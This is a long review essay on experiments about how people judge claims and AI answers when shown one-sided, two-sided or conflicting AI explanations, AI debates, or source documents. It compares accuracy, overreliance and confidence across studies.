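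The AI system in the experiment, ED2D, stages a debate between two teams of GPT-4o agents. One team has to argue that a claim is true and the other that it is false, and both can use passages retrieved from sources such as Wikipedia. A panel of AI judges then scores the two sides and gives a verdict. The researchers tested ED2D on 448 claims that Snopes had checked in the first half of 2025, and its verdict was right for 77.9% of them.

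They then recruited 200 native English speakers. One cohort of 100 judged claims that ED2D had got right, and the other 100 judged claims that it had got wrong. Within each cohort, 25 people saw no explanation, 25 saw ED2D's verdict and explanation, 25 saw the Snopes fact-check, and 25 saw both. Everyone judged ten true and ten false claims. The researchers warned them that some explanations might come from an AI and be unreliable, and offered a bonus for accurate answers.

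| Explanations shown | AI right, false claims | AI right, true claims | AI wrong, false claims | AI wrong, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 67.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| ED2D only | 80.4% | 81.2% | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| Snopes only | 85.6% | 88.8% | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 88.0% | 92.4% | 68.0% | 75.6% |

When shown on its own, ED2D's output raised participants' accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points in the first cohort, where it was correct, and lowered it by an average of 17 points in the second, where it was wrong.

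When ED2D was wrong, people who saw both sources read conflicting explanations. They judged 71.8% of claims correctly, averaged over true and false claims. This was better than the 64.2% for people who saw no explanation, but about ten points worse than the 82.0% for people who saw only the correct explanation from Snopes.

The evidence for the shortfall is stronger than the evidence for the advantage over no explanation. A rough calculation that treats every answer as independent gives a p-value well below .001 for the shortfall and about .01 for the advantage. The true p-values are probably higher, because answers from the same person are not independent. Each group also had only 25 people.

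The benefit seems smaller in people's ratings of how much they believed the claims, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without explanations, the second cohort rated true claims 0.48 points above false ones. The gap was 1.47 with Snopes alone and 0.70 with both sources. People who saw both sources believed true claims slightly less than people who saw no explanations (4.05 compared with 4.28), although they labelled more of them correctly.

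The results can also be used to estimate how much ED2D would help someone who already has the fact-check. Adding a correct ED2D explanation to Snopes raised accuracy by about three points, and adding a wrong one lowered it by about ten. If ED2D is right 77.9% of the time, these effects almost cancel out. For someone with no fact-check, the same calculation gives a gain of about eight points. Both estimates assume that people would respond the same way to a system that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, but each cohort saw only correct explanations or only wrong ones.

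People who saw only ED2D's output had also read arguments on both sides, because it included the full debate. This did not protect them when the verdict was wrong. They may have simply accepted the verdict. The arguments for the correct side may also have been weak in these debates, since the AI judges had ruled against it.

### Whether the stronger side wins

One way to compare the strength of two explanations is to look at how each changes the odds of a right answer, meaning the number of right answers for every wrong one. For false claims that ED2D got wrong, the odds were 1.48 with no explanation. ED2D's explanation multiplied them by 0.49, and the Snopes fact-check multiplied them by 2.93. If each had its full effect when people saw both, the odds would be:

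1.48 × 0.49 × 2.93 ≈ 2.1

This corresponds to an accuracy of 68%, which is what the researchers observed. For true claims, the same calculation predicts 70%, and they observed 75.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may have given each source the weight they would have given it alone. That would explain the results without assuming that the conflict caused extra confusion or extra scrutiny.

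This could also explain the result of the first experiment by Gong and colleagues, in which people were about as accurate with a pair of conflicting explanations as with no explanation. Content and social explanations had roughly equal effects when shown alone, so a correct one and a wrong one should cancel each other out. Neither kind cited outside evidence, whereas Snopes articles usually do.

The account does not fit their second experiment, where people with conflicting explanations did much worse than the control groups. For it to explain that result, the wrong explanation would have to be much stronger than the correct one in most pairs, and nothing in the published examples suggests that it was.

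It is also unclear why the Snopes fact-checks were stronger. They may have contained better evidence, but people may also have trusted them because they were written by professionals, especially after a warning about unreliable AI. In the second cohort, Snopes was always right and ED2D always wrong, so anyone who preferred the human source for any reason would have seemed good at recognising the truth. The researchers could separate these explanations by pairing some correct AI explanations with wrong human ones and swapping the labels for some participants.

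### Judging new claims without help

After the main task, three groups from the first cohort judged ten new claims, five true and five false, without explanations. This tested whether reading good explanations had made people better at judging claims by themselves.

| Explanations seen earlier | New true claims | New false claims | Overall, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 73.2% | 66.9% |
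| ED2D only | 70.2% | 81.6% | 75.9% |
| Snopes only | 78.4% | 84.8% | 78.6% |

The Snopes average of 78.6% does not match its parts, which average 81.6%. Some of the other figures are also impossible if all 25 people in a group answered every question. For example, 60.6% of 125 answers would be 75.75. The order of the three groups is the same with either Snopes average, but the exact gaps between them are uncertain.

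People who had read ED2D's explanations did better than the control group on both true and false claims, so they had not merely become more suspicious. The nine-point gap is about 22 answers out of 250, which is suggestive for groups of this size. The paper does not establish what people learned, which may have been ways of reasoning or a sense of which kinds of claims on Snopes turn out to be true.

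These people had read only correct explanations. The researchers did not give the later test to the second cohort, so it is unknown whether reading 20 wrong explanations would have made people worse at judging new claims.

### ChatGPT explanations for and against a claim

An earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), compared one-sided and two-sided explanations from the same model. Eighty people each judged 20 claims from a collection of statements that people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool others. Participants saw the claim alone or with ten Wikipedia passages found by a search system, a ChatGPT explanation with a verdict, both the passages and the explanation, or two ChatGPT explanations, one for the claim and one against it.

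ChatGPT's single explanations supported the right verdict for 78% of the claims. They raised people's accuracy from 59% to 74%, about the same level as with the search passages (73%), and took less time to read (1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5). The results are less favourable when the claims are split by whether the single explanation was right.

| What people saw | ChatGPT's single explanation right | ChatGPT's single explanation wrong |
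|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Search passages | 79% | 54% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and single explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Showing both sides largely removed the harm from wrong explanations. On claims where ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was wrong, accuracy rose from 35% to 56% (p = .009), but on claims where it was right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73% (p = .008). Because ChatGPT was usually right, people who saw two-sided explanations were less accurate overall (about 69%) than people who saw one-sided ones. They did no better than people who had read the search passages.

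The paired explanations did not always conflict. When Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to argue against a true claim, it sometimes replied that the claim was true. When arguing against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, it stated that Neptune has 14 and treated this as a contradiction. In 26.9% of the reasons people gave for their judgements, they noted that both explanations led to the same answer.

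Weak arguments like this make the right side easy to pick. In other cases, ChatGPT invented a fact to support the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The explanation supporting the claim repeated this, while the explanation against it ranked him fifth. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell from the two texts which ranking is right. Current models are better at arguing for whichever side a prompt assigns them, so two-sided explanations may now give readers fewer accidental clues than they did in 2023.

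*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) reports a similar reduction in overreliance when people judged reviews with help from an AI model. People who also saw an explanation from a second model that disagreed were less likely to accept the first model's wrong predictions than people who saw only the first model's explanation. They also agreed with the first model less in general, but their overall accuracy did not fall significantly.

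### Two-sided explanations of exam answers

In May 2026, Palod and colleagues compared two-sided explanations with several kinds of one-sided text that chatbots now show people. About 25 people per condition judged whether an AI's answers to eight science and mathematics problems were correct, and half the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school, but the problems came from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, so most could not check the answers themselves.

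Some people saw a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Others saw a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
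| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they also accepted fewer correct answers than people who saw only the argument in favour. Each figure is based on about 100 judgements, and the drop from 58.0% to 46.9% could be due to chance (p is about .12 if the judgements were independent).

In Palod and colleagues' study, people shown a two-sided explanation and people shown a reasoning trace were equally accurate overall (60.4%), and both groups accepted correct answers at a rate 21 percentage points higher than wrong ones. People shown summaries also accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than people shown no explanation. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation truly helped people distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The two-sided explanation did make people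 more cautious than the trace did, which is useful when accepting a wrong answer would be harmful.

Helpfulness ratings did not follow accuracy. People rated the argument for the answer as helpful for understanding the AI in 83.0% of cases, compared with 72.4% for the two-sided explanation and 56.5% for the trace. The argument for the answer also led them to accept the most wrong answers.

### AI debate for people with different beliefs

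Debate is also a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two AI debaters argue for opposite answers, and a person decides who is right. Proponents hope that a false position is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent can attack it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared AI debate with one-sided AI advice, using 68 participants and 121 claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views of the pandemic and half were sceptical of those views. In some sessions, two GPT-4o debaters argued opposite sides of a claim for three rounds. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one verdict, which was correct about half the time. The AI systems could cite sources, and participants could ask them questions.

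Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4% to 60.0%). The final gap between debate and the single adviser was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views (p < .01) and 4.7 points for sceptics (p = .2). Both groups gained about seven points from debate, so the larger gap does not show that debate works better for people who accept the scientific consensus. Regrouping the published counts by whether the single adviser was right shows that the difference comes from the single-adviser sessions.

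| Final accuracy | Mainstream views | Sceptical views |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 71% | 69% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the right verdict | 86% | 82% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the wrong verdict | 29% | 47% |

People with mainstream views were more easily misled by a wrong adviser. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, they gave it up about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics. Sceptics may distrust a confident adviser more in general, although they followed a correct one nearly as often. Rahman and colleagues also tested directly whether the advantage of debate depended on people's beliefs, and the result was not significant (p = .13).

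A newer experiment found a similar advantage for debate on less familiar subjects. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 about scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate (p = .028). With a single adviser, which was again wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

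The two groups started ten points apart, which makes the gains hard to compare. Some of the improvement after debate may have come from people whose first guesses were unlucky. The final scores differ by only nine points, and with fewer than 100 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues describe earlier results on debate as mixed. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they could not fully access, but debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could draw on a source text that the judge could not see. This somewhat supports the idea that the correct side needs good evidence to win. However, the debaters in Carro and colleagues' own study had no such source and still seem to have helped.

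### When a second side is worth showing

In both debate experiments, the single AI adviser was wrong about half the time, which favours debate. The published figures show roughly how accurate the adviser would have to be for its single argument to work better than two opposing ones.

| Experiment | One side: accuracy when the AI is right / wrong | Both sides: accuracy when the AI is right / wrong | One side is better if the AI is right more than |
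|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 87% / 35% | 73% / 56% | 60% of the time |
| Palod and colleagues | 74% / 42% | 68% / 53% | 64% of the time |
| Rahman and colleagues | 84% / 37% | 70% / 70% | 70% of the time |

(In debate there is no single AI verdict to be right or wrong, so both figures for Rahman and colleagues are the overall accuracy.)

The thresholds are similar even though the experiments used different models and subjects. They are rough, since the samples were small and people might follow an adviser more readily if they learned that it was usually right. Even so, ChatGPT's explanations in 2023 were already right often enough to exceed the threshold for that experiment. Two-sided explanations are therefore most useful on questions that AI systems often get wrong.

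In all three experiments, showing both sides reduced overreliance but also made people less likely to accept correct output. Another study found that it reduced overreliance without making people less likely to accept correct output. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer hard questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Everyone could question a language model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. The model's own answer was right three times out of four, and participants knew it was usually right.

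People who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong (p < .001), and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy when it was right. But they had not planned this comparison, and overall accuracy was not significantly higher with both arguments (73% compared with 69%). Neither group was more accurate than the model (75%). People who had read both arguments also had worse Brier scores, apparently because they were less confident in answers that were usually right. Unlike people in the other experiments with written explanations, they could question the model, which may have helped them recover from doubts that the opposing argument had raised.

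These comparisons count every mistake equally. For some claims, such as one about a dangerous treatment, accepting a wrong AI verdict may be much worse than rejecting a correct one. If the effects that Si and colleagues found held for an AI that is right 90% of the time, showing both sides would lead people to reject six more correct verdicts for every additional wrong one they caught. This would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong verdict did more than six times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

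## What people do when explanations conflict

Accuracy scores measure how often people reach the right verdict, but not how they respond to two conflicting explanations. To study this, researchers have examined the reasons people write down, the verdicts they revise and changes in their confidence.

### The reasons people give

In their second experiment, Gong and colleagues asked participants an open-ended question about how they had dealt with conflicting explanations. They drew four themes from the replies instead of starting with a fixed list of categories.

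Some participants used the explanations to reinforce their initial belief. One wrote that "my initial inclination towards considering the claim as true was reinforced". Another felt sure of their final choice because they had read many articles about COVID-19.

Other participants criticised the explanations. One participant had leaned towards the explanation with the clearer structure, but "as I read further, I found some gaps in its reasoning". The other explanation, which had seemed disorganised at first, then persuaded this participant.

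Participants also weighed credibility and evidence, especially when they were unsure. One decided that a speaker's position made her unlikely to say something unverified. Two others found points in favour of a claim but would not fully trust it without concrete evidence.

The last theme is that most participants relied on one type of explanation in the end, though many liked having both. Some trusted the speaker's record, while others thought a claim's wording had more to do with its truth. A few stayed undecided. One of them guessed "false" because they thought politicians' boasts are usually untrue, then became a little surer after reading the social explanation and a little less sure after reading the content explanation.

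These replies suggest that at least some people thought about both arguments. But Gong and colleagues do not report whether the people who criticised the explanations judged more claims correctly than those who used them to confirm a belief. The belief that the second explanation reinforced may itself have come from the AI, because participants in this experiment gave their first verdict after reading one explanation.

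The question was only about conflicting explanations, so the replies cannot show that conflict produced more scrutiny than agreement would have. People who read two agreeing explanations might have complained of the same gaps and lack of evidence. To find out, researchers would have to ask about both kinds of pair and have someone rate how much scrutiny each reply shows, without knowing which kind of pair it is about.

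### Whether the written reasons are reliable

People may not know how much an AI influenced them, or may not want to admit it. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), 135 people with access to an AI's predictions described their strategies. Eighty mentioned only the data they had seen, 39 mentioned both the data and the AI, and 16 reported relying mainly on the AI. Yet people were more accurate with the AI than without it, and their accuracy closely followed the AI's, so some of the 80 had probably relied on it more than they reported.

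A newer problem is that participants may have an AI write their answers. For their second experiment, Gong and colleagues recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, where this seems to be most common. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey about drones to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They found signs of AI use, such as pasted text, for under 10% of the Prolific participants and over 80% of those on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used AI, and their count includes people who may have used it only to correct their grammar.

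Other estimates vary widely. According to *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants from a popular online platform reported using language models to help answer open questions. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that looked for surveys completed by chatbots, a narrower kind of misuse. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific, which competes with Mechanical Turk, paid for the study and has not let outside researchers test its detection tool.

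Some participants in Gong and colleagues' study may have used AI to write their replies, which would make them seem more reflective than they were. The paper was first submitted in October 2024, so the replies may have been collected when AI use was less common. The study's reading test would not necessarily have excluded AI-written replies, because language models can pass such tests. Some of the quoted replies are polished and general, and others are hesitant and informal, but style is a poor guide to whether AI wrote them. Xu and Malkin cite research in which people were only slightly better than chance at recognising AI-written text.

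### Whether people changed their verdicts

Revised verdicts are better evidence in one respect, because they don't rely on self-reports. Gong and colleagues used them in their first experiment to test for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. If people given conflicting explanations had favoured the one that supported their first verdict, they should have changed fewer verdicts than the other groups and become more confident in the ones they kept.

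The results described earlier did not show this. People in all the groups rarely changed their verdicts, and their confidence in the verdicts they kept rose more with agreeing explanations than with conflicting ones. Whether the explanation at the top of the screen was correct or wrong also made no significant difference to how often people changed their verdicts.

The experiment therefore neither showed nor ruled out a confirmation bias specific to conflicting explanations. Someone who ignores the opposing half of a conflicting pair should gain about as much confidence as someone who reads a single supporting explanation. But the single-explanation groups in this analysis also included people whose explanation contradicted their first verdict, which would have lowered those groups' average gain. Gong and colleagues could make a fairer comparison by separating single explanations that supported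 the first verdict from those that opposed it.

### Contradictions within one answer

An AI can also contradict itself within a single answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that such contradictions were one of the main cues that affected whether people relied on an AI. They first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Participants who noticed a contradiction often asked follow-up questions. One participant saw ChatGPT change the date of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, checked individual facts over three more rounds of questions, and reached the right answer.

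The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 US adults recruited on Prolific. Each person answered eight hard two-choice questions with help from an AI called "Theta", whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half the answers were wrong, and half came with an explanation. Participants did not learn which answers were right.

Three of the 12 explanations written for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. The table shows how people did when Theta was wrong. The figures for answers without an explanation are averages of two published groups of equal size.

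| Explanation for a wrong answer | People who answered correctly | Rating of Theta's justification (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 3.4 |
| Consistent | 16.7% | 5.6 |
| Self-contradictory | 30.3% | 5.1 |

People were nearly twice as likely to answer correctly when the explanation contradicted itself as when it was consistent (p = .002). But their accuracy was only 3.5 percentage points higher than with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The contradictions may have removed the harm of a wrong explanation without helping people further. About 70% still gave Theta's wrong answer.

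The contradictions arose by accident in the explanations for three questions, and people may have found the wrong answers to those questions less believable even without them. None of the explanations for correct answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment also can't show whether a contradiction would make people reject a correct answer. If it did, people would be treating contradictions as a reason for general distrust rather than as a clue to where the error is.

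### Explanations without the facts that settle a claim

One reason scrutiny may not make people more accurate is that the explanations contain too little useful information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) treats an explanation as information and values it by how much it could improve a decision. Its framework gives an upper limit on how well anyone could perform with a given explanation, however carefully they read it.

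This limit can be low when explanations conflict. Suppose content explanations are correct for 70% of claims and social explanations for 60%, with independent errors. The content explanation alone is then correct for 28% of claims (0.7 × 0.4) and the social explanation alone for 18% (0.3 × 0.6), so the two conflict on 46%. A reader who always sides with the content explanation in these conflicts is right 61% of the time (28/46). If the two kinds were equally reliable, no rule for choosing between them would beat 50%.

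Readers can do better only if they already know something about the claim, or if the text itself reveals the error. Theta's explanation about Brazil did reveal it, since anyone could compare the two population figures. Neither of GPT-4o's explanations for the claim about city quarantines mentioned New York's Executive Law, so readers could not have learned about it by reading more carefully. Gong and colleagues' participants could find gaps in an argument, but a gap in an argument about tone or reputation does not show that the claim is false.

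This account fits the first experiment but not the second, where people with conflicting explanations did worse than they would have by guessing. Single explanations also seemed to help in the first experiment, although they used the same cues, so the cues may have carried some information about the claims in that experiment.

### Choosing the side one already favours

People may also examine both explanations and then side with the one that fits their existing view. The replies about reinforced beliefs support this account, but the analysis of revised verdicts offers little evidence for it. Keeping their own view would explain people's accuracy with conflicting explanations in the first experiment but not in the second.

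People may instead favour a certain kind of reason, whichever verdict it supports. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested explanations that were "aligned" in a third sense, matching the criteria a person uses to make decisions. The 167 participants first made decisions without help, and the researchers inferred from these which factors mattered to each person. Participants then made 50 more decisions, answering before and after they saw an AI's prediction and explanation. The researchers left the AI's predictions unchanged but altered the explanations in five steps, from the factors the AI had used to the factors the participant used.

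Yang and colleagues altered an AI's explanations to bring them closer to people's own criteria for predicting whether someone earned over $50,000 or would want another date. People agreed with the AI significantly more often when its explanations were at least three-quarters of the way towards their criteria. For the dating predictions, a quarter of the way was enough. The altered explanations described the AI's reasoning less accurately, so people were responding to a familiar argument rather than to better information about the prediction.

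The AI's explanations did not significantly change agreement in a third task, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. People may be more careful when a decision could affect someone's freedom. In that task, 71.8% of participants disapproved of altering explanations in this way, and 95.2% thought people should be told about it.

These results fit comments from participants in Gong and colleagues' study who relied on the speaker's record or on the wording of the claim. Someone who already prefers one kind of reason can read both explanations carefully and still choose the same kind each time. This would make them more accurate only if that kind was usually correct when the two explanations conflicted.

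Evidence from moral dilemmas suggests that people do not always want an adviser to share their conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values seemed to favour but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

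Participants in Park and colleagues' study most often chose to consult an adviser that shared their values but opposed the decision those values seemed to favour (40% of choices). This counts against a simple preference for agreement, though it also shows how appealing familiar reasons can be. However, choosing whom to consult is different from deciding whom to believe, and these dilemmas had no correct answer. The researchers also inferred the favoured decision from a questionnaire about values, so some participants may have wanted the other option all along.

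### First answers that stick

People may also keep their first answer because they have committed to it, regardless of their prior beliefs. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion, in most cases with an explanation, and then chose again. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, they switched 42.9% of the time. They were less likely to switch if they had spent longer on the first choice.

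People seemed to look more closely when the AI disagreed with them. They spent about twice as long on their second choice as they did when it agreed. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation to test whether people were reading, and 87% of those tested missed it. In that case, the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on.

People's final choices were correct 75.1% of the time when they took under two seconds and 66.8% of the time when they took over 20 seconds. They probably took longer over harder cases, so the difference does not show that thinking longer made them less accurate, but there is no sign that it helped.

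In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants with no previous experience of AI who read explanations in full sentences often changed their first answers. They abandoned a wrong answer 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and a correct answer 73.3% of the time when the AI was wrong, so the explanations hardly helped them tell when they should change their minds.

Accuracy with conflicting explanations fell when Gong and colleagues stopped asking for a verdict before the first explanation. This suggests that giving a first answer wasn't the main obstacle, although the participants and the way they saw the explanations had also changed. People were mostly wrong whichever kind of explanation came first, which makes it less likely that they were committing themselves to whatever the first one suggested.

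### Feeling better informed

People may think an explanation has helped them when it has only made them feel better informed. Kim and colleagues' participants were more confident in their answers when Theta explained a wrong answer than when it gave the answer alone (5.47 compared with 4.92 out of 7), although fewer of them were right (17.2% compared with 21.8%). They rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for correct ones (5.51 and 5.52). Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) also found that people overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, especially when the explanations are longer.

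Asking an AI follow-up questions can have a similar effect, raising people's confidence more often than their accuracy. Kim and colleagues had the people in their think-aloud study repeat each question using follow-up prompts, such as requests for a step-by-step explanation. People changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. There was limited room for improvement, since at least 33 of the 48 original answers had been correct.

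In Yang and colleagues' task about reoffending, explanations that matched people's own criteria raised trust and satisfaction without significantly changing their decisions.

This account could explain why Gong and colleagues' participants would find conflicting explanations more useful than single ones, though it is doubtful that they did, because two arguments give people more to read and consider. But if it were right, people should also feel surer of themselves, and there is little sign of that when explanations conflict. Participants' confidence in unchanged verdicts barely rose, they did not feel that they understood the AI especially well, and some wrote that the second explanation had left them less certain. People rarely feel misinformed by a single fluent argument, but two opposing arguments make it obvious that one must be wrong.

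## Experiments that let people check the evidence

Scrutiny should help more when readers can look up the facts that settle a claim, and several experiments from 2026 provide evidence on whether it does.

### Evidence beside the explanation

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 208 people each assessed verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open AI model, on eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. Each verdict came with a percentage showing the model's certainty and two boxes that people could click to read the documents behind the verdict. Half the verdicts were wrong, and half had a certainty above 50%. The researchers balanced the set so that a high percentage did not indicate a correct verdict.

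Each group read different text below the verdict. One group read an explanation that used the documents to justify the verdict. Another read an explanation of the model's certainty, which showed where the documents supported or contradicted the claim. A control group read only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

In early trial sessions, the researchers asked participants whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit, but people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore asked participants to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, and gave them five minutes per claim.

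| Text shown with the verdict | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty repeated | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People in every group used the AI's correct verdicts about twice as often as its wrong ones. The gap was nearly the same in each group, at 37 to 39 percentage points, so the explanations did not help people tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. The type of text also made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts (p = .164).

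Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily increase overreliance when people have access to evidence. But the experiment could have missed a moderate increase. People who read explanations of the verdict used wrong verdicts four percentage points more often than the control group. If every answer were independent, the data would be consistent with anything from a four-point decrease to a 12-point increase.

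The researchers suggest that explanations based on the documents make an AI's errors easier to spot. Some participants said they spotted errors by noticing that an explanation contradicted a document or contained faulty logic. But every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents protected people from being misled. Unsure participants also had a safe choice, to do more research, that a true-or-false question would not have offered.

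In Warren and colleagues' experiment, all but three of the 208 people opened at least one document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people clicked on sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Those sources were links to other websites, whereas Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same page. People may therefore check the evidence much less when a chatbot only provides links.

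Access to evidence also seems to have made people's usefulness ratings more informative. They rated the text with correct verdicts 5.30 out of 7 and the text with wrong verdicts 4.56. The difference was largest in the control group (5.16 compared with 4.24), whose text gave no reasons for the verdict. This group probably rated the text with wrong verdicts lower because the documents had cast doubt on those verdicts.

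People can still misjudge evidence once they have it. The researchers removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to judge the documents' reliability by their format and language. Many treated statistics as a sign of credibility, although misleading documents can also contain many statistics.

### Explanations in place of evidence

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave people either source material or an AI explanation, but never both. The 162 US participants checked an AI's answers to 15 questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had asked the model for "plausible but incorrect answers".

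One group could read the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked as most relevant to the answer. The last group read a language model's explanation and could not open the article.

| What people could read | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
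| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 41% |

(The last two columns are estimates from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The times cover only answers that people judged correctly.)

The explanations cut checking time by 45% compared with the full article. Overall accuracy fell by five points, and the differences between the groups were not significant (p = .08). But people with explanations caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either other group (p < .001). This had little effect on overall accuracy because most of the AI's answers were right, and people with explanations accepted nearly all of those. On these estimates, explanations would give higher overall accuracy than the full article only if the AI were right more than about 82% of the time.

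The instructions may have made the problem worse, because they told participants that a different AI would check each answer, when the researchers had actually prompted the model to justify it. For some wrong answers, the model explained why the answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. So when an explanation defended a wrong answer, people probably caught it less than 41% of the time.

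People who read explanations also trusted the AI that produced the answers more than people who read the full article did (5.4 compared with 4.1 out of 7), though its answers were equally reliable in both groups. They rated the explanations as more useful for the task too (4.5 compared with 4.1 out of 5).

### How both results can hold

Warren and colleagues gave some people an AI explanation as well as source material, while Irons and colleagues gave some people an explanation instead of source material. In both experiments, people who had source material but no AI explanation rejected most of the AI's errors (about 65% and 74%). Adding an explanation made little difference, but replacing the source material with one led people to reject far fewer errors.

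Having evidence on the page is not always enough. In Si and colleagues' experiment, search passages did not fully protect people from wrong ChatGPT explanations, but people had ten passages to search through. Warren and colleagues' explanations quoted from two documents, so readers could check a quotation quickly. The tasks in the two experiments were too different for a close comparison.

Explanations can also help without separate documents if the question itself contains the information people need. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People agreed with correct AI answers 89.2% of the time when they saw a language model's explanations, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the AI's answer. They also recovered from wrong AI answers more often with explanations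 (47.5% versus 27.5%).

The explanations therefore improved people's judgement and also made them more willing to agree. LSAT questions test reasoning about a text or a set of statements, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the question, whereas the claim about city quarantines comes with no such material.

### How the advice is worded

Advice can include the evidence itself, and its wording may affect how well people use it. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of phrasing advice. Their 98 participants judged 40 claims from a collection that includes supporting evidence from Wikipedia. After giving a first answer, participants could ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time. The researchers wrote the advice by hand from the evidence, using a different phrasing for each set of five claims.

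Average accuracy rose from 56.1% before advice to 72.3% after it. Advice that reasoned step by step raised accuracy by 21.6 points, and a direct statement of the evidence also produced a significant gain. (The paper contradicts itself about which of the two helped more.)

Advice in the form of questions did not significantly improve accuracy (p = .57), although people spent 18.3 seconds longer on each claim than they did with direct statements. For the false claim that Phil Knight created the company ASICS, the advice asked how Nike and ASICS were connected. This hint is useful only to someone who already knows that Knight co-founded Nike, and spending longer on the claim doesn't supply that fact.

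Deliberately absurd advice raised accuracy by 17.7 points. Sabouri and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may examine a claim more closely when they notice that the advice is unreliable. The absurd advice also contained useful facts. One example described the noble gases as "generous" members of high society but still mentioned that they were odourless and reacted little, the properties the claim was about.

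Participants could also have scored higher just by becoming more suspicious, because 26 of the 40 claims were false. Someone who called every claim false would have scored 65%, well above the participants' accuracy before advice. Each phrasing also had its own five claims, so some phrasings may have had easier claims than others. The researchers describe the study as exploratory for such reasons.

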